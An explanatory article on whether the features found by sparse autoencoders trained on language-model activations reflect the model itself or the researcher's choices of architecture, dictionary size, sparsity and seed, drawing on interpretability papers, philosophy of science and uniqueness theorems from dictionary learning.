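# Do sparse autoencoder features exist in the model, or does the researcher's method impose them?

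## What sparse autoencoders do and what is disputed

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It breaks that activity down into a long list of "features". Each feature is active on only a small share of inputs, and people can often briefly describe what those inputs have in common, such as apostrophes or legal language. Researchers use these features to find out what a model represents at a given moment, and they sometimes switch a feature on or off to see how the output changes.

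Since 2023, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have been among the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by breaking them down into components. Almost from the start, critics have objected that researchers make many decisions before an SAE produces a list of features, and that different decisions would have produced a different list.

### Activations, directions and superposition

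A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, each layer of the model produces a vector of numbers called an activation. Activations are hard to interpret one number at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) examined a one-layer language model whose activations had 512 numbers, one for each neuron. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

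The alternative is to look for directions. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the numbers at once, and an activation can point along it strongly, weakly or not at all. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result resembles the vector for "queen". The linear representation hypothesis extends this to networks in general. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, write it as

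activation on input x ≈ ρ₁(x)·w₁ + ρ₂(x)·w₂ + …

where each ρ is the amount of some property in the input ("is written in French", "mentions a dog") and each w is the fixed direction for that property. There is a structural reason to expect something like this. As Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out, networks consist mostly of linear operations, and a later layer can pick out a property in a single step if the property lies along a direction. The hypothesis may not cover everything. Days of the week and months of the year seem to lie on circles in some models, and researchers still disagree about whether such a circle is one two-dimensional feature or several ordinary ones that tend to occur together.

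A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly represents far more properties than that. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This overlap causes interference, because a readout along one direction also picks up a little of every other active feature that overlaps with it. Interference is low if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because few are then active together. High-dimensional spaces also help, since the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

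Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained a model to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions and varied how often the features occurred. When all five were usually present, the model kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, the model stored four features in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. They wrote that it was very unclear how far these results generalise to real networks.

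Shi and colleagues work through an example that shows both why this succeeds and where it fails. Three features lie in a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, at strength t, readouts along the three directions give t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, removes the two false readings, so recovery is exact. But if all three features are active at equal strength, they cancel and produce the same activation as when no feature is active, so no method of reading the activation can tell the two cases apart.

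### How a sparse autoencoder works

In a toy model the experimenter knows the directions. In a trained language model nobody does, and an SAE is an attempt to work them out from the activations alone. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a long list f of feature values, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximate activation x̂:

f = ReLU(E·x + b)

x̂ = D·f + c

Training sets the matrices E and D and the offsets b and c. Each column of D is one direction, and the columns together form the dictionary. The dictionary has more directions than the activation has numbers, often many times more. The one that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely has 4,096 directions for activations of 512 numbers.

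The word "feature" now has two meanings, and much of the argument depends on keeping them apart. A model feature is a variable that the network itself represents and uses, whether or not anyone has found it. An SAE feature is a unit that an SAE has learned, with the direction it writes and the inputs on which it is active. (Many papers say "latent" for the second, precisely to avoid the assumption that it is also the first.)

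In the original design, training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all feature values, and it pushes most of them to zero. The researcher sets λ, which determines the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) observe in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that reconstruction becomes trivial once the number of active features approaches the number of dimensions, so the method needs some pressure towards sparsity. Neither term measures what later layers do with the activation. Bricken and colleagues consider this an advantage because researchers can then use those later effects as an independent check.

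SAEs never reconstruct a model's activations perfectly. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

The L1 penalty has two known defects. First, training can halve the penalty without changing the output by doubling the length of every direction in D and halving every feature value. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing each direction at length 1. Second, the penalty makes feature values systematically too low, which is called shrinkage. For example, if the right value for a feature is 3 and λ is 1, the loss for a value v is (v − 3)² + v, which is lowest at v = 2.5. Several later designs avoid shrinkage by controlling how many features are active without penalizing their size. The average number of SAE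 features active on one token is called L0.

TopK, the design of Gao and colleagues, replaces the sparsity penalty with a fixed limit. It keeps the k largest feature values on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 directly. But a fixed k allows every token the same number of features, however much information the token carries. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore keep the n·k largest values across a batch of n tokens. In their experiments, some tokens had a single active feature and others had more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch.

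*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU, which gives every feature its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it pass through unchanged. The penalty counts active features instead of adding up their sizes. The researcher can set only the penalty's weight, so reaching a target L0 takes trial and error.

Matryoshka SAEs consist of nested dictionaries of increasing size, each of which must reconstruct the activation on its own (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*). The loss sums the reconstruction errors at every size. General features tend to end up in the smallest dictionary, because it has to reconstruct the activation without the rest, and specialised features among those that the larger dictionaries add. The paper's language-model experiments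 enforce sparsity with BatchTopK. Shi and colleagues object that the nesting builds a hierarchy into the dictionary, so it cannot establish that the model has one.

*Priors in Time* (2025), a paper on the assumptions behind sparse autoencoders, derives the statistical prior over feature values that the TopK and BatchTopK designs are each equivalent to. A researcher who picks an architecture therefore assumes something about how the model's features are distributed.

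### One activation, two exact answers

Take an activation with two numbers, (1, 1). One dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and rebuilds the activation as

1·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1) = (1, 1).

Another contains the diagonal direction of length 1, which is roughly (0.71, 0.71), and rebuilds it as

1.41·(0.71, 0.71) = (1, 1).

Both reconstructions are exact, so the activation alone gives no reason to prefer one. Training would favour the diagonal feature because its L1 penalty is 1.41, compared with 2 for the pair. Counting active features gives the same ranking, since the diagonal reconstruction uses one feature and the other uses two.

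If (1, 0) stands for "red" and (0, 1) for "triangle", the diagonal stands for "red triangle", the example Bussmann and colleagues use for what they call feature composition. Suppose the data also contain plain red things and plain triangles. A dictionary with the two axes reconstructs all three kinds of activation exactly, with a sparsity penalty of 1 for red things, 1 for triangles and 2 for red triangles. Adding the diagonal as a third direction keeps the reconstruction exact and lowers the penalty for red triangles to 1.41. The larger dictionary therefore describes the same network differently. Whether "red triangle" is a model feature depends on information the example doesn't include: whether later layers respond to the combination as such or to colour and shape separately.

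Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case in a footnote. An infinitely large dictionary with one active feature per token could reconstruct its input perfectly, because it would have a direction for every possible activation. It would score best on both terms of the loss without revealing any structure.

The same pressure has two well-known effects in trained SAEs. In feature splitting, several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace one feature from a smaller dictionary. For example, separate features for commas, periods and question marks may replace a "punctuation mark" feature. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some cases it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a feature for female names may come to activate on all female names except "Lily". The training objective itself favors absorption because it penalizes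 one active feature less than two.

### The researcher's choices

Six decisions shape the dictionary. In the order in which a researcher meets them:

1. The layer. Gao and colleagues took activations five sixths of the way through GPT-4, late enough to contain many features but, they hoped, not yet specialised for predicting the next token.
2. The training data. An SAE can learn only from the activations it receives. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison in which SAEs trained on sentences from one narrow task passed causal tests on that task better than SAEs trained on general text, though the general ones had also received less tuning.
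3. The architecture, such as ReLU with an L1 penalty, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU or Matryoshka.
4. The dictionary size. For the same layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with as few as 512 and as many as 131,072 features. The number of model features is unknown, so there is no correct value to copy.
5. L0. Bussmann and colleagues, for instance, ran BatchTopK with 16, 32 and 64 active features per token. Gao and colleagues found that a higher L0 made SAE features harder to explain by simple patterns of tokens but, up to a point, better at detecting properties such as sentiment.
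6. The random seed, which sets the starting weights. Training from another start can end in another dictionary.

Researchers make two further decisions after training, neither of which changes the learned directions. One is the matching rule, which determines when two dictionaries count as containing the same feature. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and a common cut-off is 0.7. Two random directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions would score far lower, but 0.7 still allows an angle of about 45 degrees. A stricter cut-off makes the same two dictionaries look less alike.

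The other is the label. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) automated this step in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. A language model reads passages on which the SAE feature is active and writes a description, then uses that description to predict the feature's activity on other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. Among the first five features in one of their dictionaries, scores ranged from 0.57 for a feature labelled "the number '5'" (and some names and nouns) to −0.11 for one labelled "actions performed by a subject or object". Even a high score can be misleading, because a description can score well when it is too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the much broader description "stop" scores well.

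This difference matters for criticism of SAEs because researchers can replace a wrong label, and the labelled feature may still exist in the model. Relabelling doesn't help if the dictionary's directions result from its size or random seed rather than from the model.

### How the hope of finding true features arose

The idea that there are correct features to find goes back to September 2022, when Elhage and colleagues published *Toy Models of Superposition*. They considered several definitions of a feature and worked with this one: a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admitted that the definition was slightly circular, but it defines features by what networks do, without reference to any method for finding them.

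In December 2022 Lee Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture, an AI safety company, posted Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They made synthetic data from sparse combinations of known directions, with twice as many directions as dimensions, and trained an SAE with an L1 penalty on it. The decoder came close to the original directions. They also proposed treating high agreement between dictionaries of different sizes as a sign of success, because there are many wrong dictionaries but only one right one. Agreement was much weaker on a real six-layer language model, and they could not tell whether they had found the right settings. One possible reason they listed was that real models might have no consistent "ground truth" features.

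Two papers in autumn 2023 applied the method to language models in earnest. Cunningham and colleagues supposed that every activation is a sparse sum of unknown "ground truth network features", and they aimed for a dictionary in which each of these has a close counterpart. Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, were agnostic about whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", though they took similar features in different models as a hint that features have some existence beyond any single model. They also deliberately chose a weak method, an SAE whose encoder resembles an ordinary layer of the model, because a more powerful algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot extract from its activations.

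Sharkey later reviewed his own report and was more doubtful. He wrote that SAEs find directions that can be separated in the activations, but that these directions need not reflect "the network's ontology" and that the features are probably too fine-grained.

Some researchers think that language models compute with definite variables and that SAEs, though flawed, find many of them. Others think that an SAE returns one of many descriptions that fit the activations about equally well, and that which one it returns depends more on the researcher's choices than on the model.

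## What it would mean for a feature not to depend on the researcher

Whether an SAE feature "exists in the model" is several questions in one. Suppose a feature is active on contracts and court rulings and has the automated label "legal language". Do the activations on those texts share a direction? Do later layers use that direction to predict the next token? And is "legal language" the right description, or would the feature be active on any long, formal sentence?

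Whether a direction exists in the activations, whether the network uses it, and whether its label is correct are separate questions. Activations may share a direction that no later layer uses, and a network may rely on a direction that researchers have mislabeled.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that part of the confusion comes from the word "feature", which researchers use both for something inside the model and for a property of the input. Philosophers call the internal item, such as a direction, the vehicle, and what it represents, such as legal language, the content. They disagree about what gives a vehicle its content. It might be the inputs that activate the vehicle, its effects on the output, or its relations to other representations. An automated label is based only on the inputs, so it may not settle whether a direction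 represents cats or merely cat-shaped things.

Whether a feature is useful is a separate question. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, gives the example of features that track which language a text is in. Researchers strengthen that information when they want a model to answer in a chosen language, and remove it when they want to search documents across languages. They can succeed at either task without learning how the original model handles language.

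### The giraffe argument

A thought experiment from an online discussion among interpretability researchers shows how a real pattern can fail to be a variable in the computation. Imagine a network that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers summarize the request in about fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers use these numbers to work out shapes. This second half draws whatever the numbers describe, and nothing in it deals with giraffes specifically.

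If a researcher trains an SAE on activations from the second half, using requests for far more than fifty kinds of animal, it may well learn features for "giraffe" and "elephant". A larger dictionary may add "fat giraffe". These labels are correct, because each feature is active when the network draws that animal. But the researcher would misunderstand how the network draws if they concluded that it had packed hundreds of animal concepts into a small space.

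If someone sets the fifty numbers by hand to describe a unicorn, the network will draw one, even if the training data contained no unicorns and the first thirty layers could never have produced those numbers. A person with only a list of known animals would have no reason to expect this.

The SAE learns animal features rather than attribute features for the same reason that it learns "red triangle" rather than "red" plus "triangle". Suppose the fifty attributes lie along perpendicular directions and each has the value 1. A dictionary of attributes needs fifty active features, with an L1 penalty of 50. A single direction for the whole combination needs one active feature with a value of √50, so the penalty is about 7.1. A TopK SAE limited to 32 active features could not activate all fifty attribute features.

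The example rests on a general claim that good summary variables can take any combination of values, which is why temperature and volume are useful for describing a gas. Sparse features are highly redundant by comparison, because if "giraffe" is active, "elephant" almost certainly isn't. On this view, an SAE finds the many separate things that a network has to summarise but misses the variables the network uses to summarise them.

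One reply is that a language model also handles Latin grammar, Rust code and political opinion pieces, and needs the animal attributes for only a tiny share of its tokens. The attributes are therefore sparse across the data, even if all fifty are active together whenever an animal comes up. A dictionary that has to cover thousands of tasks may have room for fifty attributes but not for a thousand animals. This is a good reason not to apply the example to language models unchanged, but it becomes weaker as dictionaries grow, because it depends on the dictionary being too small to include the individual animals.

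Defenders of SAEs also point out that the sparsity objective sometimes favours parts over combinations. If activations cluster at y, z and y + z, an SAE with only two features does best by learning y and z, since it can add them to reconstruct the third cluster. Whether this effect is stronger than the tendency to learn combined features like "giraffe" depends on the data, the dictionary size and L0.

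### Four views of what an SAE returns

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that SAEs can recover the model's own building blocks. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of a few "atoms" from a long fixed list, and that the activation contains enough information to work out how much of each atom is present. They prove that if the inputs also cover enough combinations of atoms, no other dictionary is as economical. They add that the theorem does not prove that atoms exist, and that its conclusion is so strong that one might even take it as evidence against the premise.

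Their intuition comes from everyday vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every morning could save effort by inventing the word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree alone, they would need to add a second word meaning "no sidewalk", which would cancel the saving. Separate words therefore work better as long as trees sometimes appear without sidewalks and sidewalks without trees.

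Peng and colleagues define atoms by inputs and activations, without reference to what later layers do. If every giraffe produced the same activation, differing only in strength, "giraffe" could satisfy the definition. Confirming their theory would show that the activations have a unique economical description, but not that the network computes with the atoms in that description. They have found the stability they predict in two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. They leave residual streams, the running activations that language models pass from layer to layer, to future work.

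In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) uses the training objective to derive conditions that any dictionary must meet if no small change can lower its loss. One condition is that no feature may be active only when another is. Since "labrador" is active only when "dog" is, such a dictionary cannot contain both, however the network represents dogs. If a researcher finds features for breeds but no general "dog" feature, that result therefore reflects the loss and is not yet evidence about the network. Dorrell also cites Hindupur and colleagues (2025) on how an SAE's architecture, such as TopK or JumpReLU, determines which concepts it can extract.

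Dorrell's conditions depend on the data as well as the objective, so none of this makes SAE features inventions. Sparse features that vary independently meet the conditions easily. The conditions are for an idealised SAE with an L1 penalty, and a dictionary can satisfy them without being optimal. Peng and colleagues expect a large enough dictionary to contain both "dog" and "labrador", while Dorrell expects splitting to continue as the dictionary grows. Part of this disagreement comes from their assumptions, because Peng and colleagues limit the number of active features and Dorrell penalises the total size of their activations.

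Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, argue that some of the stable structure is in groups of features. Two directions at right angles span a plane, and so does the same pair turned by 45 degrees within that plane. Two SAEs could therefore cover the same plane without sharing any feature in it. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that this explains much of the variation between SAEs trained from different seeds. Their claim is about the features that change between runs, and in their main experiment, on GPT-2, many other features returned in nearly every run as single directions.

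Other researchers treat an SAE as a useful way to break down activations, without claiming it is the only one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) reach this view because features vary with dictionary size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) support it by comparing SAEs trained with different random seeds. On this view, researchers should judge a dictionary by whether it helps with the task at hand.

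These views lead to different expectations:

| View | After retraining with a new seed | In a larger dictionary | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has atoms | Common features return | Common features persist, and general features lost to splitting come back | Common features keep changing as dictionaries grow, even with a suitable L0 |
| The objective shapes the dictionary | Features may differ but obey the same constraints | Splitting continues | General and specific features coexist in an optimal dictionary trained with the L1 loss |
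| Some structure is shared only as subspaces | Some single features change, but the space they span returns | No definite prediction | The space spanned by the unstable features changes too |
| The dictionary is useful but not unique | Features may change | Features may change | Different seeds, sizes and architectures converge on one dictionary |

Some of these views could be true together. The training objective could prevent "dog" and "labrador" from coexisting as features while leaving thousands of unrelated features stable. A model could also have atoms in some regions of activation space and only shared subspaces in others.

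### Real patterns and independent checks

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed in "Real Patterns" (1991) that a pattern is really in the data if some description that uses it is shorter than a list of the data item by item. The "giraffe" feature meets this standard if its name and a strength can replace fifty numbers with little error. The infinitely large dictionary that Gao and colleagues describe does not, because it has a separate entry for every possible activation and so saves nothing once the length of the dictionary is counted.

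Dennett also accepted that two observers could find different patterns in the same data, each tolerating different errors, with no deeper fact that makes one of them right. In this sense, a small, rough dictionary and a large, accurate one could both describe real patterns. But compression is a relation between a description and the data. A pattern can compress the data whether or not later layers use it, so the giraffe argument still applies.

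The philosopher of science William Wimsatt offered a different standard in his work on robustness in the 1980s. He argued that scientists have good reason to believe in something they can detect in several independent ways, but warned that agreement is much weaker evidence if the methods share a source of error. Ten SAEs that differ only in their random seed share the same data, architecture and loss, so they are far from ten independent methods. Agreement between an SAE and a method that doesn't reward sparsity would be stronger evidence.

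Williams and colleagues question the search for what they call the "One True Decomposition". Biologists study organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. They argue that feature splitting looks like a failure only to someone who expects a single correct dictionary. They recommend judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and expect the answer to vary with the purpose, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception.

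This defence works better for dictionary size than for random seeds. An organ and its cells are different levels of one body, and biologists can explain how the cells make up the organ. A "punctuation mark" feature and separate features for commas and question marks might be related in the same way. Two dictionaries that differ only in their seed don't describe different levels, so someone has to show how one translates into the other. Gerasimov and colleagues attempt this by showing that unstable features span similar subspaces.

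Pluralism also doesn't justify "giraffe" as an account of how the network draws. Williams and colleagues want decompositions that support intervention, and a researcher couldn't predict the unicorn from a dictionary of animals. The dictionary could still work well for a more modest purpose, such as detecting which animal the network is about to draw.

### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

Two position papers from 2026 apply ideas from causal inference to the problem. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability needs causal reasoning. They distinguish three kinds of question: whether a feature goes along with a behaviour, whether changing the feature changes the behaviour, and whether the behaviour on a particular prompt would have been different if the feature had been. Evidence for one does not automatically support the next. Training an SAE produces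 a sparse description of the activations, which on its own is the weakest kind of evidence, while the claim that the SAE's features are the model's unique set of concepts is among the strongest claims.

Joshi and colleagues also explain that evidence often does not identify a single answer, but only narrows the possibilities to a group of explanations that the available tests cannot tell apart. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis of those data can separate a sentiment feature from a topic feature. Separating them would require texts in which sentiment changes without topic, or topic without sentiment.

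Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, a call for disclosure, want papers that make causal claims to state the assumptions on which those claims rest. For SAEs they list four:

- The dictionary recovers the model's true basis rather than an arbitrary alternative.
- Its features have no simpler parts.
- Each feature stands for one coherent concept.
- The dictionary contains all the features that matter causally.

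They then audited ten well-known interpretability papers, three of them on SAEs or related methods. None had a section devoted to such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. None included a test that could have shown a core assumption to be false, though three partly examined how their conclusions would change if an assumption failed. Five treated a measure such as an ablation effect or a feature's apparent clarity as support for a causal claim without stating what would make that inference valid, and three more did so with some caveats. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, clearly distinguished the measure from the causal claim.

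A larger audit of thirty papers again found no dedicated section in any of them. Between 19 and 26 of the papers used a measure of success in place of an argument for identification, depending on the rule for resolving disagreements between two coders. All six SAE papers did so even under the stricter rule.

The larger audit's result of zero out of thirty means little, because the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, where a section on assumptions would not normally appear. They also agreed poorly on whether papers disclosed their assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. The smaller audit did search the main texts, but it had a single coder and a hand-picked sample. Some of its details are also doubtful. Lin and Liu say that Bricken and colleagues studied features in GPT-2, but the model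 was a one-layer transformer. They also record no explicit statement of assumptions in that paper, even though it openly leaves undecided whether models are fundamentally made of features.

If a researcher steers with an SAE feature and the output changes as expected, this shows that the feature's direction can influence the output, but not that the direction is a basic unit or that another dictionary would have contained it.

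### Four criteria

A feature that does not depend on the researcher should reappear when the autoencoder is retrained, persist across dictionary sizes and score better than random controls. The network should also use it in its computation. A "giraffe" feature could pass the first three tests, and it could pass a careless test of whether the network uses it.

One criterion is that a feature reappears when the SAE is retrained from different starting weights. This rules out accidents of those weights, but every run uses the same data and loss, so a distortion caused by either can recur each time. If training favours a "female names" feature that ignores "Lily", agreement between seeds does not show that the network itself treats "Lily" differently. A feature that fails to reappear may still reflect something in the network, because two SAEs may use different axes to describe the same plane.

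*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that even a perfectly stable dictionary may not determine which of its features are active. For example, a dictionary might contain the four directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The activation (1, 3) equals the first direction plus 3 times the second, but it also equals about 2.83 times the third plus 1.41 times the fourth. Both descriptions use two features, so a rule that only limits the number of active features allows either.

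A feature that doesn't depend on the researcher should be stable across dictionary sizes. One that appears at only one size may exist only because of that setting. But persistence is limited evidence that the network uses a feature, because a large and frequent cluster in the data can produce a feature in every dictionary whether or not the network treats it as a unit. For example, a "giraffe" feature might remain as the dictionary grows, while a "fat giraffe" feature appears beside it. Conversely, a general variable that the network does use may disappear because L0 is too low for it to be active alongside more specific features.

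One test is whether a feature scores better than random controls. Researchers can randomise the SAE or the network it describes, and Lamsiyah and colleagues note that these controls test different things. A random dictionary gives the score possible without learned directions, and an untrained network gives the score possible from the text and architecture alone. Such controls are needed because automated labels can score well even on random structure, as Joshi and colleagues point out. Beating both controls shows that training mattered, but not that the feature is real, since training also taught the drawing network to produce similar settings for all giraffes. A real feature can also fail the test. For example, a network may use the identity of the current word, which an untrained network also carries in its activations.

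*Causal use* is the criterion closest to the definition of a model feature, and the easiest to apply too loosely. Adding the "giraffe" direction to the drawing network's activations would probably produce a giraffe, because that direction combines suitable values for all fifty attributes. A better test would change tail length alone and check whether only the tail changes. If so, the later layers respond to attributes separately, and "giraffe" is a convenient name for a combination of them.

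Interventions can also give misleading evidence about what a network uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that changed a model's answer through a pathway the model had not used before. Conversely, ablating a feature that the network does use may change nothing if another pathway can perform the same function. And if a network uses a whole plane, a change along almost any direction in it can affect the output, so a causal effect does not show that the network uses the pair of axes an SAE learned rather than another pair in the same plane.

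## Mathematical results on when a sparse dictionary is unique

Researchers in signal processing and neuroscience studied sparse dictionaries long before anyone trained one on a language model. One question was whether data built from sparse sums of a fixed list of directions could also be sparse sums of a different list. Under fairly general conditions the data could not, which is the main theoretical reason to hope that an SAE can find features that do not depend on the researcher. Other results show that the SAE's loss would distort the dictionary in certain ways whatever the network does.

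### When only one dictionary fits

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, suppose that every data point has the form

y = A·a

where the columns of A are m directions and a is k-sparse, meaning that at most k of its m entries are nonzero. They ask when a rival description y = B·b, also k-sparse and with the same number of directions, must be the same as the original. Two differences are unavoidable. Anyone can renumber the features, or double the length of a direction and halve its values, without changing y. The data have a unique sparse coding if these are the only differences, which in symbols means A = B·P·D, where P reorders the columns and D rescales them.

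The theorem places one condition on the dictionary and another on the data. The dictionary must satisfy the spark condition:

if A·a₁ = A·a₂ for two k-sparse vectors a₁ and a₂, then a₁ = a₂.

The dictionary must not give any data point two k-sparse descriptions. This is equivalent to any 2k columns of A being linearly independent, which is impossible for an overcomplete dictionary in fewer than 2k dimensions. The previous section's example of four directions in a plane violates this condition for k = 2. The condition is easy to satisfy in higher dimensions. With 512-dimensional activations, randomly drawn directions almost surely satisfy it for every k up to 256.

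The condition on the data is much harder to meet. For a given A, drawing k + 1 random data points from every possible set of k features is enough. Then, with probability one, any method that reconstructs the data exactly with k active features has found the original dictionary, with no condition on B.

The case k = 2 shows why this works, though the general proof is harder. Data points that mix features 1 and 2 lie in a plane. A rival dictionary has only finitely many pairs of directions, so if the plane contains enough points, several of them must use the same rival pair. That pair must then span the same plane. Points that mix features 1 and 3 determine another plane in the same way. The two planes meet in a line, which is the direction of feature 1, and the rival dictionary must contain it. If feature 1 always occurred with feature 2, there would be no second plane to determine the line.

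Hillar and Sommer connect the theorem to an earlier finding on photographs. Researchers used a random matrix to compress small image patches to half as many numbers, then trained a dictionary on the compressed patches. The dictionary's directions looked like noise, but the patches associated with each learned feature showed the same edge-like patterns as a dictionary trained on the uncompressed patches. This is encouraging for SAEs because superposition also compresses many sparse features into fewer dimensions.

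The theorem can't be applied directly to a language model, because it requires data from every set of features of a given size, and a dictionary of 4,096 features contains about 10⁸⁰ different sets of 32. Fewer sets may be enough in practice, since this condition is sufficient but perhaps not necessary. The theorem also assumes exact reconstruction, which SAEs never achieve. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) addresses noisy signals.

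*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* contains a version closer to actual SAEs. It replaces the spark condition with one that tolerates error, a restricted isometry property. For feature values z and dictionary D,

(1 − δ)·‖z‖² ≤ ‖D·z‖² ≤ (1 + δ)·‖z‖²

so the dictionary roughly preserves lengths. In the classical form this must hold for every combination of features up to a certain size. Here it has to hold only for combinations that arise by pooling the active features of two actual inputs. If two SAEs both satisfy it, both reconstruct nearly every input with an error below ε, and the data are varied enough, then their directions and feature values agree up to order and sign. The remaining disagreement shrinks to zero as ε does. The theorem is about agreement between training runs with unlimited data. The paper treats such agreement as a prerequisite for finding a model's true concepts,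 which is a stronger claim.

The data are "varied enough" only if, for every feature, two randomly chosen inputs sometimes share that feature and no other. "Labrador" fails this test if "dog" is active on every labrador, because any two inputs that share "labrador" also share "dog". The theorem therefore doesn't cover data with strict hierarchies.

It is also unclear whether the features of language models overlap little enough for these results to apply. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) think high overlap between feature directions in these models is probably unavoidable. Overlap allows several sparse combinations of features to produce the same activation.

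### Atoms and the recovery principle

In the classical theorem the rival dictionary has the same size and the same sparsity as the true one. Nobody knows either number for a language model, so Peng and colleagues let both vary. Their postulate is that the activation f(x) on every input x satisfies

f(x) = A·z(x)

where A has M directions of length 1, called atoms, and z(x) has at most K nonzero entries, none of them negative. A must also satisfy a lower isometry condition: ‖A·v‖ ≥ γ·‖v‖ for some fixed γ above zero and every v with up to 2K nonzero entries. This ensures that the activation determines how much of each atom is present.

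The uniqueness theorem requires the inputs to be "rich". For every set of K atoms, there must be inputs that activate exactly those atoms, and these inputs must not all fit into a finite number of subspaces of fewer than K dimensions. If K is 2, for example, every pair of atoms must occur together in infinitely many proportions.

Suppose there are 100,000 atoms, at most 50 of which are active on any input. The theorem then limits every rival dictionary that reconstructs all activations exactly and satisfies the isometry condition:

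- No rival can describe every input with 49 features or fewer, however large it is.
- A rival with fewer than 100,000 directions needs at least 100 features on some input.
- A rival with exactly 100,000 directions and at most 50 active features is the atomic dictionary itself, perhaps in a different order.

Richness excludes the dictionary with a separate direction for every activation, because infinitely many proportions would require infinitely many directions. No real dataset is rich in this sense, because a finite collection of texts produces only finitely many proportions.

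The fifty attributes would be natural atoms for the network that draws animals, but the training data lack richness because the requests combine attributes only in the ways that known animals do. If each animal has a fixed combination of attributes, all the activations lie on a finite number of lines, one per animal. The theorem then doesn't guarantee that the attributes are the only sparse dictionary. A dictionary with one direction per animal reconstructs the activations exactly, using a single feature at a time. Requests for arbitrary mixtures, such as unicorns, would remove that alternative.

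An SAE is also much smaller than M, perhaps, and only approximates the activations. Peng and colleagues address this with what they call the recovery principle. A dictionary of size m should contain the most common atoms in its training data, and larger dictionaries should contain more of them. The proof requires the following:

- Every input activates exactly K atoms, and the dictionary also uses at most K features.
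- No atom always accompanies another. Whenever atom i is active, atom j is absent with at least some fixed probability.
- The strengths of the active atoms spread over their whole range, without gaps or concentrations.
- Training comes close to the best possible result, with a reconstruction error no more than a constant multiple of the lowest that any such dictionary can reach.

Under these assumptions, the dictionary recovers atom i if

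pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

where pᵢ is the share of inputs on which the atom is active, T(m) is the sum of these shares over all atoms less common than the m-th, and C is a constant. The inequality compares an atom with everything the dictionary has no room for. Suppose the i-th most common atom has a frequency proportional to 1/i². The sum beyond m is then roughly proportional to 1/m, so the theorem covers a number of atoms proportional to the square root of m. Quadrupling the dictionary only doubles the number of atoms it is guaranteed to contain, and the guaranteed share of the dictionary shrinks towards zero.

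Peng and colleagues call this guarantee fairly weak and report that in simulations SAEs recover a much larger share of the atoms. They used AI to prove the final versions of the theorems and published machine-checked versions in Lean, a language for formal proofs, so doubts about the theory are mostly about its assumptions.

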